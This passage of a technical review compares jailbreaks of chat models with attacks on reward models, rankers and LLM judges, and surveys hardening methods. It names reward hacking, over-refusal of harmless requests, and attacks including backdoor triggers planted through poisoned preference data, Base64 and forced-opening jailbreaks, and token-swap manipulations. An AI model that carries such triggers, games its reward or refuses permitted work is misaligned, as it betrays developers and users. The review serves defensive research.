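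This is mild evidence that a jailbreak aimed at a chat model doesn't also confuse a model judging the reply. But the task was fairly easy, because refusals are short and reply length alone identified most of the harmful replies. Jev was also asked directly about harm, whereas a reward model has to combine harm and helpfulness in one number. A request presented as fiction or research might make a detailed answer look helpful enough to outweigh the harm.

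### When a flaw in the reward model becomes a jailbreak

Poisoned preference data is the clearest example of a weakness passing from a reward model to a chat model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a secret trigger word to each, and marks the more harmful response as better. They simulated this by changing part of a public set of about 42,500 human comparisons, then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often the models scored the safe response higher.

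| Share of data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 43% | 45% |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | 42% |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | 30% |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | 29% |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | 28% |

Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, pushed the reward model's accuracy with the trigger below the 50% expected from guessing. With 5% of the data poisoned, the model was wrong about as often as it had been right before, which suggests that it had reversed its preferences. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

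The chat model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward models to train chat models of both sizes. The trigger worked reliably only when at least 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned. At 4%, the reward model was wrong about 70% of the time when the trigger was present, but the chat models still behaved safely. At 3%, the attack worked if the developer ran the reinforcement learning stage twice over the data, or if all the poisoned requests were about one topic, though the trigger then had little effect on other topics.

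RLHF filtered out small amounts of poisoned data, but with larger amounts, the trigger worked even on kinds of harmful requests that the model had never seen in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not produce such a general trigger.

A single annotator would struggle to supply 5% of a large company's data. The experiment also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that developers reuse the annotators' prompts in reinforcement learning. But developers can't screen out the attack by removing harmful requests, because they collect such requests to teach the model to refuse them.

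Later estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs vary widely. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which 0.5% was enough to plant a trigger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) describes theoretical work suggesting that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

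*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in DPO training to make a Pythia model and a Qwen model express negative views of AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. Learning a preference between two given answers does not always change what a model writes. This may also be why Rando and Tramèr's chat models resisted poison that had already corrupted their reward models.

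*GREAT* (2025) extends these attacks to triggers that still work in forms the model never saw in training. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, extended them to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, where there is no reward model to corrupt. They planted a trigger by poisoning less than 2% of the data.

### Competing objectives and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave two influential explanations for why jailbreaks work. They tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then the leading models.

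Their first explanation was competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. For example, the attacker can tell the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic sentence, after which a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation. This worked on 22% of harmful requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting.

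The second was mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The best version of an attack using Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, got GPT-4 to answer 34% of harmful requests. The strongest combination of methods succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4.

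Models that don't refuse requests can also have competing objectives. In an LLM ranker, a hidden command competes with the task of judging relevance, which Qian and colleagues call "priority confusion." A scalar reward model has no such conflict when it runs, because it has only one task. Its conflict comes from the preference data, where some annotators favor helpfulness and others favor caution, and its single score has to reflect both.

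Mismatched generalisation applies to every scoring model, because human comparisons cover only a tiny part of the text the network can process. A chat model that decodes a request and answers it has used a real ability that safety training failed to restrict, but a reward model that scores gibberish above GPT-5's answer has made an error that involves no hidden ability. Wei and colleagues also distinguish jailbreaks from attacks that cause a model to make errors.

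*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model responds differently when the same harmful request is reworded. This broader description fits both chat models and scoring models. Tamber and colleagues require something similar of scoring models, but only in one direction. A manipulated text may score lower than the original but should not score higher.

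### Where the comparison breaks down

LLM judges and rankers share chat models' weakness to hidden commands, so defences against prompt injection matter for them. These defences do little for scalar reward models, dense retrievers and trained rerankers, which don't have that weakness.

In a jailbreak, the attacker controls the request, but in an attack on a scoring model, the attacker usually controls only the document or response being scored.

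A policy in training can exploit only strings it has some chance of writing, so a defender should expect text with lower perplexity than GCG produces. Li and colleagues found strings that fool judges with perplexities between 1 and 100. Xie and colleagues measured GCG's jailbreak suffixes at around 100,000, and Li and colleagues put strings from such methods at a million or more. A perplexity filter that stops GCG would therefore miss most reward hacking.

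Failure is harder to define for chat models than for scoring models, because a chat model can fail by refusing harmless requests as well as by complying with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 chat models and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 41% of harmless requests but still complied with 12% of harmful ones.

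A developer could make a chat model perfectly safe but useless by having it refuse everything. A scoring model has no equivalent to blanket refusal. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, so the only way to improve the model is to get more comparisons right.

### Do strings found on one kind of model fool the other?

There is no obvious reason for a jailbreak string to raise a reward model's score. The attacker optimised the string to make a chat model start an answer, and a reward model doesn't write answers. If such a string did raise the score, the two models would probably be processing it in similar ways.

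Jailbreaks transfer only moderately well even between chat models. In the comparison in *SoK* (2026), the attack that transferred best succeeded on about 43% of attempts on average. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that transfer depends on how strongly the jailbreak works on the original model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. If this extends to scoring models, a jailbreak string would be most likely to work on a reward model built from the chat model it was developed on, since the two start with identical representations.

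Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence of transfer to a reward model. They took strings that had fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter model that rates responses from 1 to 5. The strings raised the share of rejected responses that LMUnit rated at least 4 from 38% to an average of 81%.

This small test covered one target from the same family as the source. Li and colleagues call LMUnit a scalar reward model, but Malik and colleagues list it among LLM judges, so the strings may only have transferred from one judge to another. The strings also came from a marking task, not jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show that a string that breaks a chat model's refusals would raise LMUnit's score.

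One weakness that carries over from chat models to scoring models is sensitivity to the format of chat conversations. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained special symbols, speaker markers, references to an answer, or words like those in a verdict. The rate at which the remaining strings fooled Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama, fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. A search company or AI developer could block this kind of attack by cleaning the input. But on Qwen3-30B the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary phrases fooled it too.

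### Size, training and resistance to injected instructions

Larger LLM rankers were mostly easier to command, and Wei and colleagues had found a similar pattern in one kind of jailbreak. Requests encoded in Base64 worked on GPT-4 but almost never on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't read them. A popular role-play jailbreak worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, succeeding on 97% of requests compared with 75% for GPT-4. A more capable model can understand more attacks, but it may also learn more from safety training.

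Training can affect a model's resistance to attack far more than size does. Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat come from the same pretrained network and have the same number of parameters. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a GCG suffix optimised for each model succeeded on 37% of new harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and 1% to Llama-2-7B-chat. Vicuna-13B was only slightly more resistant than Vicuna-7B, with an attack success rate of 29%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* likewise concludes that the data and methods used after pretraining affect safety in ways that architecture doesn't explain.

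Resistance also didn't consistently rise or fall with model size in the newer injection tests described earlier. In *INFUSE*, the small GPT-5-Nano was the most resistant of the three GPT-5 models, but in Caville and colleagues' tests Claude Sonnet 5 was more resistant than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The LLM rankers whose larger versions were easier to control with injected instructions were mostly open models from 2024 and 2025. Developers may have since trained their strongest models to ignore such instructions, which would weaken or reverse the pattern. But the studies also used different attacks and tasks, which could also explain their different results. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same ranking attacks on models of several sizes with the same training against injections.

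Making reward models larger seems to help little with safety judgements. Malik and colleagues turned Llama chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters into reward models by training them on the same data. The smaller one chose the right response 89.6% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench 2, and the larger one 88.4%. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, reward models and chat models with 13 billion parameters were about as easy to poison as those with 7 billion.

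A chat model's training doesn't reliably carry over to a reward model built from it. Starting from Llama's chat version instead of its pretrained version raised the reward model's safety score from 82.7% to 89.6%, but the same change with Qwen lowered the score from 83.1% to 79.8%.

Scoring models also help determine how well chat models resist attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training in which one model attacks and another defends. In its jailbreak exercises, the attacker's reward depends on how closely the defender's reply matches the most harmful answer possible, as measured by a scoring guide, and the defender learns to keep that score low. The attacker could exploit the scoring by putting harmful text in its own request and asking only for a translation, which would earn a high score without giving a user anything new. The researchers therefore reject such requests, along with any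 that don't look like a plausible conversation.

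## Training scoring models to resist manipulation

In adversarial training, developers train a model on manipulated texts so that it learns to score them correctly. The correct scores are hard to know because nobody has labelled the manipulated texts. Tamber and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that a manipulated text not outscore its original, rather than setting a target score.

### A penalty for rewarding an edit

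At each training step, Tamber and colleagues make an edited copy of every text and add a penalty if the copy scores higher:

loss = ordinary loss + w × max(0, edited score − original score)²

The penalty is a squared hinge loss, and w sets its strength. If w is 1 and the original text scores 2.0, a copy that scores 2.5 adds 0.25 to the loss, and one that scores 3.0 adds 1. A copy that scores 1.5 adds nothing, because garbled text may deserve a lower score.

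The method needs no human labels and assumes only that the edits rarely improve a text. Tamber and colleagues applied the penalty to random character and word edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences. For pasted queries, they instead allowed an irrelevant passage to score higher once it contained the query, but not higher than a relevant passage.

Each training copy gets only one round of editing, while the attacks described earlier can take 512 steps. This limits the compute needed for training, and an attacker has less to build on if few single edits raise the score. But the model never trains on text that has already been edited a hundred times, and long attacks spend most of their steps on such text.

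### Shifting embeddings and rewording texts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the tokens' embeddings instead of the tokens. Tamber and colleagues add a small random shift to every embedding, including those of the query or prompt. They then move the embeddings in the direction that increases the ordinary loss fastest, while keeping the total shift within a fixed limit. The model trains on the original and shifted embeddings together.

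For example, suppose the gradient of the loss at a token is (0.5, −1.0) and the step length is 0.1. The embedding moves by about (0.045, −0.089), which should raise the loss by about 0.11. PGD can move the embedding in any direction, unlike HotFlip, which can only replace it with the embedding of another real token. But the nearest useful token may lie outside PGD's distance limit, so a model that resists these small shifts may still be vulnerable to word swaps.

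In paraphrase training, a language model rewords each text, and the loss includes the squared difference between the original's score and the paraphrase's score. This penalty applies whether the paraphrase scores higher or lower than the original. If the original scores 2.0 and the paraphrase scores 1.5, the penalty adds 0.25, whereas the hinge loss would add nothing.

### Protection against one attack often fails against another

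Tamber and colleagues trained models with each method at three strengths. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against their 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium strength, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Training | Random edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
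| Random edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |

Training on random edits gave some protection against HotFlip, and training on HotFlip gave some protection against random edits, but neither helped much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the errors they caused. It also made the reward model somewhat harder to attack with token edits, more so than PGD training did. Tamber and colleagues don't explain this result, which is surprising because PGD is much closer to a token swap than sentence insertion is.

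The reranker didn't get this wider benefit. Training it on inserted sentences slightly raised HotFlip's success rate, from 97.9% to 100%, and training it on random edits raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. These changes are small, but they show that training a model against one kind of attack doesn't necessarily protect it against others. Tamber and colleagues point out that developers usually protect chat models by training against PGD or gradient-guided swaps, so those models may also remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

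The researchers also calculated the correlation between training strength and resistance, on a scale from −1 to 1. These correlations can make a defence look better than it is, because they measure how consistently resistance rose, not how much. For the retriever, HotFlip training had a correlation of 0.81 with resistance to HotFlip, but training at medium strength only raised the average attack from 16 steps to 18, and every attack still succeeded.

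### Combining the methods

Tamber and colleagues then combined PGD with the three kinds of edited text in training, choosing one kind of edit at random for each text to save computing time. They left out paraphrases because these had helped little. The next table compares ordinary training with combined training at medium strength.

| Attack | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
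| Random edits | 99.7% → 93.5% | 94.2% → 80.8% | 93.3% → 62.7% |
| HotFlip swaps | 100% → 100% | 97.9% → 94.5% | 95.3% → 64.7% |
| Masked-model swaps | 100% → 100% | 93.8% → 92.4% | 99.3% → 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 31.2% → 10.4% | 21.1% → 0.3% | 2.33% → 0.03% |
| Inserted query | 4.3% → 1.3% | 3.1% → 0.03% | not tested |

Because the attacker can search for so long, the number of steps shows more of the improvement than the success rate does. HotFlip averaged 272 steps against the hardened reward model, up from 94 before hardening. Much of that increase comes from failed attacks, which count as 512 steps each. Successful attacks took an estimated 141 steps, up from about 73.

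Token swaps proposed by a masked language model remain the main weakness. None of the training examples used them, and the edited text looks less like the gibberish the scoring model learned to reject. Tamber and colleagues point out that some of the higher scores may be deserved, since even a single swap often fits the context well. Still, of the three kinds of token edit, these swaps produce text closest to what a policy writes in RLHF.

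The results for inserted sentences are much better, but the test sentences came from the same two sources as the training sentences. The reranker may also fail to keep advertisements out of search results, because a page can still rank first even if adding an advertisement slightly lowers its score.

Hardening the models reduced their accuracy only slightly or not at all. Average nDCG@10 rose from 57.0% to 57.7% for the retriever and from 61.5% to 62.4% for the reranker. The reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. The small effect is partly by design, since the researchers chose the medium strength of each method to minimize ordinary loss on held-out data. A developer willing to give up some accuracy might get more protection.

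### Training policies on the hardened reward model

To test whether this helps in RLHF, Tamber and colleagues trained policies against the ordinary and hardened reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty. They then used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to compare the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to 1,774 prompts, presenting each pair in both orders.

| KL penalty (λ) | Hardened reward model's policy wins | Tie | Ordinary reward model's policy wins |
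|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |

The policies trained on the hardened reward model also drifted less from their starting point. Tamber and colleagues interpret the two results together as a sign of less reward hacking.

The hardened reward model's policy won by a small margin, with about 52% of comparisons under the weaker penalty and 53% under the stronger one, counting each tie as half a win. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test measures variation between prompts, not between training runs. Retraining with a different random seed could plausibly change the result by a few percentage points.

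An LLM judged the comparison, which adds another uncertainty. Any fixed bias in its verdicts, such as one toward longer answers, would distort the comparison only if one policy exploited it more than the other. That could happen here because training against the two reward models produces different habits, and nobody checked the verdicts against human ones.

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from less reward hacking. Hacking should be worse with the weaker KL penalty, so a hardened reward model should help more there, but its lead was smaller, although the difference could be chance. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model also beat the original chat model, by 55.5% to 39.2% with the weaker penalty, so these runs may not have gone far enough for hacking to do much damage.

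Better accuracy on ordinary text doesn't seem to explain this either. A more strongly hardened reward model had a higher loss on ordinary text than the unhardened one, yet its policies won by almost the same margins.

### Training a policy to find the errors

The edits in these experiments are ones that researchers thought of in advance. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead train a policy to look for whatever errors a reward model has. Their method, Adv-RM, repeats four steps:

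1. Train an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low.
2. Keep only the responses on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.
3. Pair each of these with a reasonably high-scoring ordinary response, and label the attacker's response as the worse one.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that one.

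If a response beats the target model's average for the prompt, the attacking policy's reward is

target model's score − k × second model's score

The researchers tried values of k between 8 and 12, after scaling both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With k = 10, a response that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gets 21. A response that scores 3 with the target and 2 with the second model gets −17, because both models score it highly and it may be good. An ordinary RLHF policy trained on the target would favor the second response.

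The heavy weight on the second model is essential. In a test that used a gold reward model in place of human judgement, 93% of attacks met a strict standard of success with the heavy weight, compared with 16% with equal weights.

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. An attack succeeded if the target model preferred the attacker's response but the evaluator preferred the other response.

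| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 3 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each model had a different flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model gave them to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one gave them to responses without punctuation.

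On the smaller Nemotron model, the human annotators and the Llama judge disagree widely. Part of the gap may come from the rule that an LLM judge had to prefer the same response in both orders. But Bukharin and colleagues also warn that the attacks may fool the judges. If so, an LLM judge can miss the errors that adversarial training is meant to remove, which is another reason to be cautious about the 46% to 43% result.

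### What Adv-RM changes, and what it misses

After two rounds of the loop, the attack no longer worked on the new reward model. This shows resistance only to this attacking policy. An attacker that uses token swaps or scrambled output, as TOMPA does, might still succeed.

When Bukharin and colleagues used a reward model hardened with Adv-RM for RLHF, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the test with a gold reward model, however, the policy's peak score was only slightly higher. Adv-RM mostly prevents the decline after the peak, so a developer who could tell when to stop training would gain little from it.

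Two rounds of adversarial training took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for ordinary RLHF with the same models. Performance fell when the researchers used many more than 1,000 adversarial examples. They suggest that the attacker's responses are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them.

Adv-RM can find an error only if the two reward models disagree about it. When both overrate long answers, for example, the attacker isn't rewarded for writing them. Ensembles have the same limitation.

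Disagreement can also mislead because the second model may be the one that is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues measured the correlation between disagreement and quality, as scored by the gold model. It was −0.70 for the attacker's responses, so greater disagreement usually meant a worse response, but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. These results support using only extreme cases as training examples. They also suggest that subtracting a penalty for disagreement throughout RLHF, as some ensemble methods do, mostly adds noise.

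### Finding errors with one reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM that doesn't need a second reward model. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it favors the responses people rejected. At each step, it takes this policy's five most likely next tokens and picks one that raises the reward while keeping the text fairly fluent. Because the policy favors bad responses, the result should be a bad response that the reward model scores highly. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM uses an ordinary policy and picks tokens that lower the reward.

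They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that are easiest for the reward model, which they expect to influence it most. They then correctly label the responses that reverse the correct order, add them to the training data, and train a new reward model. This increases the training set by about 10%, because each selected pair can supply both a good and a bad response.

Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one set of human comparisons and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each set had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. Training from scratch was important. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples alone, its accuracy on the second set fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

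The robustness tests altered responses in four ways: padding them with extra words, misspelling harmful words, repeating those words and capitalizing them. The hardened model's accuracy fell less on average, although it did slightly worse with capitals. But the tests altered the preferred response and checked whether it still beat the rejected one. They therefore measure whether a good response loses unfairly, and give little evidence about whether a bad one can win unfairly, which is what a policy would exploit.

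### Giving paraphrases the same score

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had more success with paraphrases than Tamber and colleagues. They built *reWordBench*, a test of 28 changes that should not affect which response is better. The changes include typos, translation into Spanish and back, extra quotation marks, and popular jailbreak prompts placed around harmful requests. Most apply to both responses, so a good reward model should keep the same preference.

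A reward model was trained to predict human ratings, with the same squared penalty for scoring a paraphrase differently, and the penalty had a weight of 10. The table compares this model with an ordinary reward model on the original test and the changed versions.

| Type of prompt | Original: ordinary → paraphrase training | Changed: ordinary → paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
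| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the loss of accuracy from changing difficult chat prompts roughly halved, from 16.6 percentage points to 8.7. Only about half of that reduction came from the new model doing better on the changed prompts, and the rest came from it doing worse on the original ones. On safety prompts, the new model did worse on both versions, so its smaller loss of accuracy isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues note that the training data contained no dedicated safety examples.

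The gains elsewhere extend well beyond paraphrases. On difficult chat prompts, the loss of accuracy from paraphrasing stayed about the same, but the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples helped much less, which suggests that the penalty matters, not just the additional text.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the weak results of Tamber and colleagues, because the reWordBench changes are fixed in advance, while a token-swap attack keeps searching until it finds a change that works. A model can become more consistent under ordinary variation and still have errors that such a search will find.

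Wu and colleagues also used the ordinary and paraphrase-trained reward models for best-of-64 selection and for fine-tuning on the selected responses. Responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the ordinary one. The judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the training paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned some of the judge's preferences.

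### Editing the output layer

All these defences require training a new reward model. HARVE, a method by Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, changes only the weights that a scalar reward model's last layer applies to a response's features. It starts with pairs of responses in which one is good and the other contains a known trick, such as an invented legal authority or the removal of necessary caveats. For each kind of trick, the researchers take the pairs that fool the reward model and average the difference in features between the two responses. This gives a direction associated with that trick, and they edit the weights to remove its influence:

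new weights = old weights − s × (the part of the old weights along these directions)

Suppose there are two features, the weights are (3, 4), and the trick's direction is (1, 0). A dishonest response is 2 higher than the good one on the first feature and 1 lower on the second. With the original weights, it leads by 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2 points. With s = 1, the weights become (0, 4), and it trails by 4 points.

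The researchers chose values of s between 1.1 and 2.5 for their eight reward models. Any value above 1 reverses the effect of the direction, so the model gives lower scores to responses with those features. At s = 1.25, the first weight in the example becomes −0.75. An honest response with the same features would also lose points.

To test the method, Liu, Bo and colleagues built a set of 1,203 response pairs, mostly about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini rewrote each good legal response to include one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs. The researchers then edited out each reward model's weakness to the three or four tricks that fooled it most. On new examples of those tricks, the share of pairs in which the model preferred the good response rose from an average of 62% to 86%. Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples, mixed with ordinary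 comparisons, reached only 70%. These averages, calculated from the results for each model, imply that editing produced a gain of 24 percentage points, slightly more than the 21 the paper states.

Five models improved on tricks the researchers had not edited out, and three got slightly worse, by up to 1.9 points, although the paper says all eight improved. Average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a separate test, rose from 56% to 62%. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because the researchers considered RM-Bench results when choosing s. One model accounts for about half of the total gain.

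HARVE is attractive because it needs few examples and very little computation. But it can only counter tricks that someone has already identified and collected, whereas Adv-RM searches for new ones. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not use the edited models in RLHF, so we don't know whether a policy would learn to exploit another error.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

These experiments can show that a defence stops certain attacks, but not that it stops every attack. Tamber and colleagues say that none of their methods protects perfectly against any attack, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that REFORM protects against every rewording.

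Certified robustness is a stronger standard. It requires a mathematical proof that no edit of a specified kind can change the result. For a reranker, the proof might show that an irrelevant passage cannot enter the top ten even if an attacker replaces up to three of its words.

Testing every possible edit is infeasible even when an attacker can replace only three tokens. With a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 500 quadrillion ways to replace exactly three. A proof must therefore bound the score across all of them at once. That proof would not cover a fourth replacement or an inserted sentence, and the ranking could still change if someone edited a competing passage.

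Pathmanathan and Huang suggest seeking guarantees for a region of the model's internal representations instead of a list of edits. One proof could then cover many rewordings. But to use it, a developer would also have to show that the rewordings an attacker might choose stay within that region.
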